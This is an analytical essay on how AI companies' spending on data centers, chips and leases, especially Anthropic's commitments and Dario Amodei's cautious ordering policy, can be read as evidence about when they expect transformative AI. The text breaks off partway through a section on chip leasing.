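# What AI Companies' Spending on Computing Shows About When They Expect Transformative AI

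## What is being built, and why people read it as a forecast

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A handful of technology companies are building them at a pace with few precedents in private industry. The five largest spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, spent about $381 billion on long-lived assets in 2025 and will spend roughly twice that in 2026, according to company filings and forecasts compiled in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Some of the people who approve this spending expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, within a few years. Others doubt it but are also spending at record rates.

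Many observers nevertheless treat the spending as a forecast. Executives risk little by talking, but a data center that nobody needs can ruin a company, so purchases should be a better guide to what executives expect. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people want or believe from what they choose instead of what they say. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, lists capital investment among the inputs with real predictive value because it "reflects informed bets by actors with skin in the game." Wachter and Wachter go further and use the investment figures to estimate future economic growth.

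Companies are buying the same things whether or not they expect AGI soon, so an outsider cannot tell what a company expects just from seeing it order as many chips as it can get. Any evidence has to come from how much each company buys, for how long, on what terms and for what use. To interpret those details, a reader needs some idea of who buys what from whom, how long a data center takes to build and what it costs.

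### AGI, transformative AI and timelines

Companies define AGI differently. Sarma and colleagues use a definition close to the one in OpenAI's founding charter: systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center." Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, and the term covers any AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution.

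AGI and its economic effects could arrive years apart. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei sketched a slow case in which the "country of geniuses" exists in 2028, when AI revenue is still in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, and revenue reaches the trillions only in 2030. When the revenue arrives matters more than when AGI does to someone deciding how many data centers to pay for, because the revenue has to cover their cost.

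A timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AGI or transformative AI will arrive, such as some chance by 2028, a larger chance by 2035, and some chance of never. Executives usually give a single date when interviewers ask for one, but a date only summarizes the distribution. Amodei's hunch was 2026 or perhaps 2027, and he said he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two. To a company deciding how much to spend, the spread of the distribution matters at least as much as its midpoint. Two executives might both name 2029 as the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, though one is nearly certain it will come between 2028 and 2031 and the other sees a one-in-four chance that it comes after 2045. The first can fairly comfortably sign a ten-year lease that depends on AGI, while the second would face at least a one-in-four risk of paying for the whole lease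 without it.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, was 2116.

### Who builds and who pays

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Most AI capex comes from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers, chiefly the five named above. They use some of the computing themselves, and most rent out a large share.

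OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have mainly rented their computing. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that about a third of the computing coming online in 2026 goes to these two developers, much of it in data centers that others build and rent to them. Rent usually counts as an operating cost, so a developer can spend heavily on computing and report little capex. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

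Newer companies called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Crusoe, also own data centers and sell computing to customers including the hyperscalers. Wachter and Wachter find that four neoclouds and the AI developer xAI together spent about $38 billion on capex in 2025, on top of the five large firms' total.

Chip designers are further back in the supply chain. Nvidia leads, AMD and Broadcom compete with it, and Google and Amazon have their own chips, the TPU and Trainium. Designers mostly pay other companies to make their chips, above all TSMC of Taiwan, which buys its most advanced machines from ASML of the Netherlands. Memory makers receive a growing share of the money, and Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory now accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips.

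One Anthropic project shows how many parties can have a stake in the same computers. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion program of American infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the program, none of it borrowed by Anthropic. With up to $34.5 billion in loans from investors, a company created for the purpose is buying more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's TPU systems to lease to Anthropic for five years. Separate project companies at five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct buildings that the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and pass on to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying for the chips, Broadcom absorbs part of the lenders' losses, and Google gives similar support if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

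These parties are betting on different things. Anthropic is betting on its own sales, while the lenders are betting on Anthropic's payments, the resale value of the chips and the guarantors' credit. A landlord with a well-guaranteed tenant doesn't need an opinion about AGI. The same gigawatt can also appear as a developer's commitment, a landlord's capex and a chip designer's revenue, so adding the three together counts it three times.

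Developers use computing for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing large amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. The developer pays for it before the model has earned anything. Inference runs a finished model, for customers or for the company's own staff. It grows with use and brings in revenue when the users are customers. Buying computing does not by itself determine how much goes to training and how much to inference. Amodei described companies as choosing the total first and then finding out from customer demand how much remains for research.

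### From land to working chips

Empty land is worth little to a data center developer. Sites that already have a large power connection, permits, equipment and a construction pipeline are scarce, according to Epoch AI's study of the Anthropic project.

The power connection is often the slowest part. The utility has to study the new load, plan transmission upgrades, order equipment, get approvals, and build the lines and a substation. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* reports that this took 12 to 18 months in 2022 and now takes four years or more, with a wait of two to four years for large transformers alone. Some developers burn gas on site instead. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes this plan for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, part of its Stargate program, with a grid connection to follow. But gas turbines also have a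 long lead time, which the International Energy Agency's 2026 study puts at five years, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp. The newsletter also reports that only 5.6 of the 70 gigawatts of proposed on-site generation are under construction.

Construction itself is quicker. Epoch AI tracks it through satellite images and permits, from land clearing to the finished roof, then allows about 150 days for crews to fit out the interior, install the servers and connect the network. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) lists large American sites that take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, though some of that time is projected. xAI built its first Colossus site, which was smaller, in a record 122 days.

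Companies can finish in two years, even though a grid connection takes four, mostly by starting from a site where someone else has already waited for a connection or by generating power on site. A short construction time is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the industry could expand if every company decided to at once.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes around half a year, a major upgrade to a chip factory about two years, and a new leading-edge factory four to five years. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year to the wait. Memory is also in short supply, and the IEA expects the shortage to last at least through the end of 2027 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*).

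Projects also fall behind schedule. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to half of the data centers due that year could be late, and that up to 11 gigawatts of the year's planned capacity showed no sign of construction. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so a site with no sign of construction in late February would normally open in 2027 at the earliest. In September, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) described shortages of skilled labor and equipment, as well as local opposition, that threatened even projects backed by big technology companies.

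A decision to buy computing today is therefore a bet on demand one to three years ahead. An executive who signs in December 2026 can expect working computers between late 2027 and late 2029, and will then owe payments for years (five, for Anthropic's leased chips). Amodei illustrated the risk with Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion a year of computing on that assumption and revenue reached only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. Even an optimistic company therefore orders less computing than its forecast implies, so an outsider who infers the forecast from the order will underestimate the growth the company expects.

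### What a gigawatt costs

The industry measures data centers by the power they draw. A gigawatt (GW) is one billion watts, enough for around a million American homes. Since mid-2024, the record power for a single site has doubled about every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Some power figures cover only the computing equipment, while others cover the whole facility, including cooling, and are typically about 1.3 times as high.

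That distinction explains part of why published costs vary so widely. The estimates come from Epoch AI, the broker Bernstein, Nvidia and the server manufacturer Foxconn. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports the Bernstein and Nvidia estimates, and Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports Foxconn's.

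| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | $44 billion to build | Equipment power: $30 billion of computing hardware and $14 billion for land, buildings, electrical gear and cooling |
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | About $30 billion to build | The same kind of site, per gigawatt of total facility power |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | $38 billion to build, $0.9 billion a year to run | Equipment power at a typical hyperscaler site on the US grid, with no power plant of its own |
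| Bernstein, late 2025 | $35 billion to build | Racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips at $5.9 million each, of which $2.5 million is physical infrastructure |
| Nvidia, 2025 | $50–60 billion to build | Probably later and dearer generations of chips, in Bernstein's view |
| Foxconn, June 2026 | Up to $47 billion to build | Up to 3,557 racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at about $9.1 million each, plus the rest of the site |
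| Amodei, February 2026 | $10–15 billion a year | The yearly cost of having the computing, roughly what a developer pays in rent |

The estimates differ almost entirely on the price of the computers and roughly agree on the other costs. Foxconn's racks come to about $32 billion, which leaves about $15 billion for everything else. Bernstein's infrastructure share also works out to about $15 billion, and Epoch AI's 2025 figure was $14 billion.

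Building costs and rents are harder to compare, because one is a lump sum and the other a yearly charge. Epoch AI converts the first into the second by asking what yearly payment would recover each dollar, with a return on capital, over the life of the asset. The answer is 24 cents for servers and networking and 13 cents for buildings. If the $38 billion divides into roughly $24 billion of equipment and $14 billion of facility, a split that reproduces Epoch AI's result, the sum is:

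$24 billion × 0.24 + $14 billion × 0.13 + $0.9 billion ≈ $8.5 billion a year.

A landlord who charges $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt therefore earns a fair margin, provided that the chips last as long as Epoch AI assumes. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the chips are worth running for only three years, which makes the cheaper leases unprofitable, and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Over five years, a tenant pays $50–75 billion per gigawatt, more than the site cost to build. This is one reason the headline value of a computing contract can look so large next to companies' capital spending. Dylan Patel says rents have also begun to rise.

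Inferring a timeline from purchases like these takes several steps, which have to be done in order. The first is to settle what a choice can reveal about the beliefs of the person who makes it. The second is to separate binding contracts from announcements that a company can drop. The third is to compare each company's contracts, revenue projections, power deals and accounts with what its leaders say in public. Each apparent sign of a belief about AGI also has to be weighed against other explanations, since a company might buy the same computers to serve customers it already has, to keep up with a rival or because lenders are generous.

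## How a spending decision can reveal a belief

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to learn what consumers want without asking them. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she has shown which she prefers. If she is consistent, she will not switch to the rejected basket while she can still afford the first. The method requires only data on prices, budgets and purchases, but it assumes that the shopper knows what is in the basket. A company that orders a data center doesn't know what the computers will earn, so its order depends on what it expects as well as on what it wants.

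The statistician Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) how to infer what people expect from the bets they choose. Suppose an executive is offered a choice between a ticket that pays $1,000 if AGI arrives by 2030 and one that pays $1,000 if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 balls is red. If she takes the AGI ticket when 30 of the balls are red and the urn ticket when 40 are, she puts the probability of AGI by 2030 between 30% and 40%. Because both tickets pay the same prize, how much she values money or fears risk doesn't affect which one she picks.

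Even then, the prize has to be worth as much to her in a world with AGI as in one without it. If she expects AGI to make everyone rich, an extra $1,000 in that world means little to her, and she will choose the urn more often than her beliefs alone would justify. Conversely, the head of an AI company may value owning computers when AGI arrives far more than the revenue alone would warrant, and so may buy them despite thinking AGI is unlikely.

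With a real data center, the prize isn't fixed, and companies may value it differently. Suppose a site costs $50 billion and will be worthless unless AGI arrives by 2030. A company that sees a 50% chance of AGI by then and would value the site at $100 billion if it arrives will break even on average. So will a company that sees a 10% chance and would value the site at $500 billion. Both might make the same investment, though one thinks AGI is five times as likely as the other does. Their attitudes to risk and their access to credit, chips and power also affect what they buy. To infer a company's belief from its spending, an outsider has to learn these other things separately, from its contracts, accounts and statements about how it plans.

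### How much to order before demand is known

A company buying computing is in the position of a newspaper seller who must choose the day's stock before seeing any customers. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. Suppose each unit of computing costs c, earns revenue r if a customer uses it, and fetches a resale value s if nobody does. One more unit gains the company r − c if demand is high enough to use it, and loses it c − s if not. Let F be the probability that the last unit goes unused. F rises with the size of the order, so each extra unit is a worse bet than the one before, and a company that wants the highest expected profit stops when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

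(r − c) × (1 − F) = (c − s) × F

which gives

F = (r − c) / (r − s)

The company does best by ordering an amount that demand will fall below with probability F. When r = 2, c = 1 and s = 0, F is one-half, so the company orders its median forecast of demand.

This rule treats losing a dollar as no worse than failing to earn one. A company that could go bankrupt can't treat the two as equal, and may plan for a bad case, such as the 10th percentile of its forecast (the level demand has a 10% chance of falling below). How much less it then buys depends on how uncertain demand is. Growing businesses often describe demand with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of demand follows a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation of 1, the 10th percentile is e^−1.28, or about 28% of the median, so a company that buys only what it would use in that case buys about 28% of what its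 median forecast calls for.

A less cautious company might order more than it would use in the bad case, as long as it could still pay the bill. With r = 2 and c = 1, selling 28 units brings in 56, which pays for 56 units. The table compares these policies with two others, using the same forecast, revenue and cost throughout.

| Ordering policy | Order, as a share of the median forecast | Median forecast implied by an order of 100 |
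|---|---|---|
| Highest expected profit, with half the cost recoverable by resale | 154% | 65 |
| Highest expected profit, with no resale value | 100% | 100 |
| Highest expected profit, with shortfalls filled later at 1.5 times the cost | 65% | 154 |
| Able to pay the bill at the 10th percentile | 56% | 180 |
| Buys only what it would use at the 10th percentile | 28% | 360 |

The same order of 100 is consistent with a median forecast anywhere from 65 to 360. That range is about as large as the differences between companies that commentators tend to interpret. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* compared Anthropic's reported plan for at least ten gigawatts with the more than 30 gigawatts of partnerships that OpenAI announced in 2025. Two companies with identical forecasts could differ by that much if one planned for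 its median and the other for its 10th percentile.

### Why Amodei does not buy more

Amodei has roughly described Anthropic's policy. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025, he said the company wanted an amount of computing it could pay for even in the 10th-percentile scenario, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. That is closer to the 56% row of the table than to the 28% row. He also said that Anthropic's margins determine how much of a buffer it has, as Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reported. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since a higher r relative to c lets a company pay for a larger order in the same bad case. At the time, he did not know whether revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026.

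Two months later, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei how this caution fitted with his forecasts. Anthropic had predicted systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. Patel argued that the market for such systems would be worth trillions of dollars, so a company that expected them should want the largest data center it could get. He thought buying conservatively made more sense for someone with "more moderate timelines."

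Amodei gave a 90% chance that the "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. He split the remaining 10% about equally between shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan, and doubts about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He also had a hunch, which he described as more like 50/50, that the "country of geniuses" would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three.

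He was less sure how soon the revenue would follow. Customers have to approve, install and learn to use new software, and a newly invented drug still has to go through trials and manufacturing. He thought the trillions in revenue might come one or two years after the geniuses, or possibly as many as five, though he doubted it would take that long. A company that bought computing for mid-2027 would go bankrupt if the geniuses came in mid-2028. He preferred to risk having too little computing for a very fast boom.

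His example of going bankrupt on $800 billion of revenue is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes the company planned to spend all of its expected $1 trillion of revenue on computing. At r = 2 and c = 1, serving $1 trillion of demand costs $500 billion, which the company could easily pay from $800 billion of revenue. His other example is stronger. If revenue grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold, $10 billion becomes $250 billion in two years instead of $1 trillion, and even the $500 billion order would ruin the company.

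Fast growth also means that a small delay can greatly reduce revenue on a given date. If revenue grows tenfold a year, a six-month delay cuts it by a factor of 3.2. If Amodei's uncertainty about when the revenue will arrive has a standard deviation of six months, his 10th-percentile revenue is 23% of his median. With a standard deviation of a year, it is 5%. For a company that expects revenue to double each year, with the same six-month uncertainty, the figure is 64%. A leader who expects explosive growth therefore has good reason to order computing for a smaller share of forecast revenue than a leader who expects steady growth. On this point Amodei's answer is sound, and a cautious order for 2027 is consistent with the timeline he stated.

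Amodei's answer assumes that computing has no good use until customers want it. Patel objected that a country of geniuses could start its own companies if existing ones were slow to hire it, or could work on AI research. Amodei asked how much more a company would gain from $1 trillion of computing a year than from $300 billion. Patel said it would gain a lot if a competitor was buying $1 trillion's worth. Amodei conceded some gain but thought the risk of bankruptcy outweighed it. But if AI can do nearly all intellectual work, it should be able to find some that is profitable, and a five-year wait for revenue becomes hard to explain. His position is coherent only if the economy limits what even very capable AI can earn at first. An observer who doesn't believe in that limit will read the same orders as a sign that the company expects transformative AI later.

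He also said that no hedge could save a company that had bought too much, but that is true only if nobody else wants the computers. In May 2026, Anthropic rented all of xAI's Colossus 1, which VentureBeat reported had more capacity than xAI's chatbot users needed. *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that the rent was $3–4 billion a year for 300 megawatts, or $10–13 billion per gigawatt. That is within the range Amodei had given as the normal yearly cost, so xAI's surplus apparently lost little of its value. But xAI was renting out computers during a shortage. If demand for AI disappointed every company at once, they would all be trying to sell, and the resale value would be low.

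Anthropic had to rent Colossus 1 because it had ordered too little computing power. Amodei told a developer conference that the company had planned for anything from slight to tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew 80-fold (CEOInterviews, *Dario Amodei on company growth*). The 80-fold figure is an annual rate, despite the title of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, so revenue roughly tripled in the first quarter. By May, annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, according to Epoch AI, close to the higher of the two figures Amodei had mentioned for the whole year.

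The shortage has been expensive. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found $5 billion of costlier short-term computing in a single quarter in Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. In a November survey cited by the analyst Nick Patience, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the past 30 days, against 37% for ChatGPT. The shortage doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders disbelieved their own forecasts, because a company that orders 56% of its median forecast should expect to run short about 72% of the time. Ordering less makes shortages more likely but is safer because, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, the company owes fixed payments for computing and its customers can leave whenever they like.

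If Anthropic follows the policy Amodei described, its orders reveal more about its pessimistic forecast than about its median forecast. The company owes $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). It should therefore expect to have at least that much from sales, savings and borrowing even in a bad year. With more cash, it could place larger orders without changing its beliefs about AGI. In November, Amodei defended the commitments by comparing them with Anthropic's cash and annual revenue, and said that the company still tries not to overestimate the computing it will need, as the Chinese outlet 界面 (Jiemian) reported in *Anthropic CEO回应9000亿美元AI投入承诺* (2026).

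Patel suggested that such a position would also suit someone who thought AI was ten years away from generating trillions of dollars. Amodei rejected this and made a prediction that can be checked against future orders. He found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach the trillions before 2030, and treated 2030 as the latest plausible date. If that is his slow case, fear of buying a year too early explains a small order for 2027 much better than a small order for 2030. Companies will have to order most of their 2030 capacity by about 2028. If Anthropic then has credit and willing suppliers, but orders only enough for its share of a market worth hundreds of billions, it will be acting on a slower forecast than the slowest one Amodei called plausible. The smaller order would also make sense if he had publicly revised his forecast by then, or if Anthropic expected to win a smaller share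 of the market than before.

### Paying for the right to expand

A company that is unsure about demand can also put off part of the decision. It can start with land and a power connection, which take the longest to get, and order the more expensive chips later. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to decide later, with better information.

Take a one-gigawatt site at Epoch AI's 2025 prices, $14 billion for the site itself and $30 billion for computing hardware. Suppose that the finished site would earn $80 billion over its life, after running costs, if demand took off and $10 billion if it didn't. The company could order everything today. Or it could build the site, see what happened to demand and order chips only if it needed them. The delay would cost it $10 billion of sales in the good case, and in the bad case it would own an empty site that is worth nothing.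 If p is the probability that demand takes off, the expected profits in billions of dollars are:

Everything now: 80p + 10(1 − p) − 44 = 70p − 34

Site first: (80 − 10 − 30)p − 14 = 40p − 14

Building the site first is the best plan when p is between 35% and 67%. A company that thinks demand has a 50% chance of taking off should therefore secure the site and wait to buy the chips. In this example, an outsider who sees the company buy only land and power can infer that it puts the probability at 35% or higher. If the company also orders chips, the outsider can infer at least 67%.

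A chip order is weaker evidence of what a company believes when chips are scarce. If chips were so hard to get that waiting would cost the company $30 billion in sales instead of $10 billion, building the site first would never be the best plan, and the company would order everything once p passed 49%. It would then need less confidence to place the same order. Shortages of chips and memory in 2026 may have pushed companies to order early, whatever their leaders believed about AGI.

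Contracts can contain options too. According to Epoch AI, Fluidstack has a ten-year lease at Lake Mariner, one of the sites being built for Anthropic, with two options to extend it by five years each. These options let Fluidstack keep the site for longer without committing it to pay for the extra years. A right to cancel similarly lets a buyer limit its loss.

These arrangements can also test Amodei's timeline sooner than the orders for 2030 can. A leader who expects enormous demand within a few years but fears bankruptcy before it arrives should be eager to pay for rights to expand, since they cost little if demand comes later than he expects and are worth a great deal if he is right. If Anthropic turned down such rights at reasonable prices, that would count against his stated timeline more than a cautious order for chips does.

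### How much likelier is this spending?

To judge what any purchase shows about a leader's beliefs, an observer can ask how much more likely the purchase would be if the leader expected AGI soon than if the leader didn't. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. The observer multiplies their initial odds that the leader expects AGI soon by this ratio to get the updated odds.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain chief executive expects AGI within five years. If 90% of executives with that expectation would place a particular chip order, and 60% of executives without it would too, the ratio of those two percentages is 1.5, and seeing the order should raise the observer's estimate to 60%. If 30% of executives with the expectation would sign an unusual contract, but only 3% of the others would, the ratio is 10, and seeing the contract should raise the estimate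 from 50% to 91%. The contract is strong evidence even though most executives with the expectation wouldn't sign it either. The dollar value of an order matters only through its effect on the ratio. A $100 billion order is no evidence that an executive expects AGI if any well-run company in the same position would place it.

Not placing an order is also evidence. In the chip example, 10% of the believers and 40% of the others would not have ordered, so an observer who sees no order should lower the probability that the executive is a believer from 50% to 20%. If someone says that an executive would have behaved the same way with or without the belief, they cannot use that behavior as evidence for or against it.

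Observers can multiply several ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. A lease, a chip order and a power contract for the same site usually follow from one decision. If each has a ratio of 2, multiplying all three gives 8, when the correct combined ratio may be close to 2.

The percentages have to be estimated through judgment and comparison. Purchases by leaders who doubt that AGI is near show what a company would do without the belief. Past sales can also show what a company would do if it simply expected its recent growth to continue. For example, an executive who had no opinion about AGI and just expected sales to keep rising could well have signed the contracts for Anthropic's $50 billion program of November 2025. Anthropic's revenue was less than $9 billion, but it had been growing tenfold a year. If growth slowed to threefold, revenue would still reach about $80 billion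 by the end of 2027, while the program, spread over five years, would cost around $10 billion a year before interest.

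## Telling firm commitments from announcements

A commitment is evidence of what a company's leaders believe only to the extent that the company would lose money by backing out. A headline figure may describe a contract that binds the company for 20 years or a plan it can cancel at any time without penalty, so an outsider has to find out how much the company is obliged to pay. The table ranks the usual kinds of promise from weakest to strongest.

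| Kind of promise | Where an outsider can find it | What it costs to walk away |
|---|---|---|
| Press announcement | News releases and interviews | Embarrassment |
| Letter of intent | Press leaks, and rarely filings | Legal fees, sometimes a deposit |
| Option | Notes to the accounts, or the contract itself if the company files it | Whatever the company paid for the option |
| Contract with a termination right | Notes on commitments, often as an "up to" amount | Payments during the notice period, plus any cancellation fee |
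| Take-or-pay contract (the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity) | The buyer's purchase obligations and the supplier's backlog of future revenue | The unspent part of the minimum |
| Signed lease not yet begun | A note to the accounts, since the lease joins the balance sheet only when it starts | Usually the remaining rent, less what a new tenant pays |
| Cash spent | The cash-flow statement | Everything except the resale value |

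The ranking is rough, because two contracts of the same kind can have very different exits.

Listed American companies describe their commitments in reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter and after major events. A private company can keep its commitments secret until it has to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public. Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026 and amended it in November, so outsiders can now check its contracts in more detail than those of OpenAI, which has no public filing of its own.

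Some commitments appear only in the supplier's filings. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' reports and found 18 relationships, but both sides name each other in only four. The cloud company Akamai disclosed an $11.6 billion contract with Anthropic, worth 39% of Akamai's revenue each year, but Anthropic does not name Akamai in its prospectus. Alphabet, which has a contract ten times as large, refers to Anthropic only as "a private company."

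### From press release to payment

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of Google's TPU chips, without giving a price. The Decoder soon reported that Anthropic would spend $200 billion with Google's cloud business over five years, or $40 billion a year. In its prospectus, Anthropic put its minimum spending at $114.5 billion over just over seven years. It later raised that figure to $121.3 billion, or about $16.5 billion a year.

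The reported figure could still be right, because the two numbers may cover different agreements, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Anthropic also plans to buy more TPU capacity from Google and others for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125–150 billion. Anthropic leaves this purchase out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on prices, how much the suppliers deliver and whether certain conditions are met.

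An announcement can also understate spending and overstate computing by giving the minimum a company will spend and the maximum capacity it might get. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised more than $100 billion over a decade for up to five gigawatts. The prospectus confirms the spending, with a minimum of $110 billion over ten years. But Amodei put the normal cost of a gigawatt at $10–15 billion a year, so $11 billion a year would rent only about one. Even if Amazon's own chips are cheaper and the capacity arrives gradually, the minimum probably pays for far less than five gigawatts.

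In June, Particle's *Anthropic Signs 12+ Preliminary U.S. Data‑Center Leases Totaling Over 1 GW* described agreements at the letter-of-intent stage. Anthropic was still discussing whether Google would guarantee the rent. Neither side normally has to complete a deal at this stage, so preliminary leases show little more than where a company is looking for sites.

Anthropic gets something like an option when it leases a building before choosing the chips. Its strategy, according to its prospectus, is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (quoted in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, Global Data Center Hub, 2026). This strategy is consistent with Amodei's stated timeline, but Anthropic also says its customers already want more computing than it has, which would be reason enough to secure buildings.

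A right to terminate can make a firm commitment much smaller than the announced figure. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, but after initial periods that end in early 2027, either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. At the full rate of $3.1 billion a month, the notice period would cost Anthropic about $9 billion.

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much harder to leave. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum spending at $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver, and Microsoft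 told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from others was running late.

Anthropic's largest category of commitments is leases that have not yet begun. Their value rose from about $50 billion at the end of 2025 to $321.4 billion at the end of June 2026 and $451.2 billion at the end of September. According to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), Anthropic can terminate some of these leases, and others depend on the landlord getting financing or permits. This makes them weaker commitments than the cloud minimums.

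Cash spent on property and equipment is the firmest evidence of commitment, but Anthropic spends little this way because it rents most of its computing. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub.

### Why the published totals differ

Anthropic reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, in the November 10 amendment to its prospectus. Press totals from the preceding weeks were much smaller, including those in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* and Forlini's (2026) *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, as well as two October totals from Kahn. Anthropic first gave its own total in a November 2 amendment, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

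| Source of the total | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, September | $517 billion | Computing deals known before the prospectus was public |
| Kahn, October 26 | $475 billion | Cloud purchases |
| Kahn, October 26 | Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| Forlini, October 26 | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of commitments, plus the conditional TPU purchases for 2028–2031 |
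| Anthropic, November 2, in Rijo | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September 30 |
| Anthropic, November 10, in EconoTimes | $900.9 billion | The same categories, updated |
| AIStockWire, November 14 | $671.5 billion | Computing contracts, including "up to" amounts but not data center leases |

Journalists had to build their own totals in October because Anthropic had left its total blank and its accounts ran only through June 30. As of that date, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments in addition to the $321.4 billion of leases. It signed or enlarged about $245 billion of further obligations over the summer and early fall. These three amounts add up to $832 billion, which is within 10% of the November figure. The sum is only a rough check because some of the categories overlap.

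Kahn writes that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion, including $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, SpaceXAI and Microsoft. But the $389.9 billion includes all of the $120.5 billion that Anthropic might spend with SpaceXAI, most of which it can cancel. Forlini dates the $417 billion of commitments to December 31, 2025. That date can't be right, because Anthropic then had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and about $50 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

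Even the $900.9 billion includes both firm and less firm commitments. The three cloud minimums make up about 31% of it, and leases that had not begun by the end of September make up about half. AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of the contracts in its narrower total as non-cancelable and $218 billion as partly cancelable. Anthropic could also end up paying more than the headline figure, because that figure leaves out the conditional TPU purchases and some of the company's power arrangements pass on fuel costs without a cap.

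### Who owns the chips and who takes the loss

Anthropic has agreed to pay $125.2 billion over five years, before interest, to lease TPU systems. It can borrow part of this rent from Broadcom, which helps design the chips. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* reports that the loan could cover about a third of the total.

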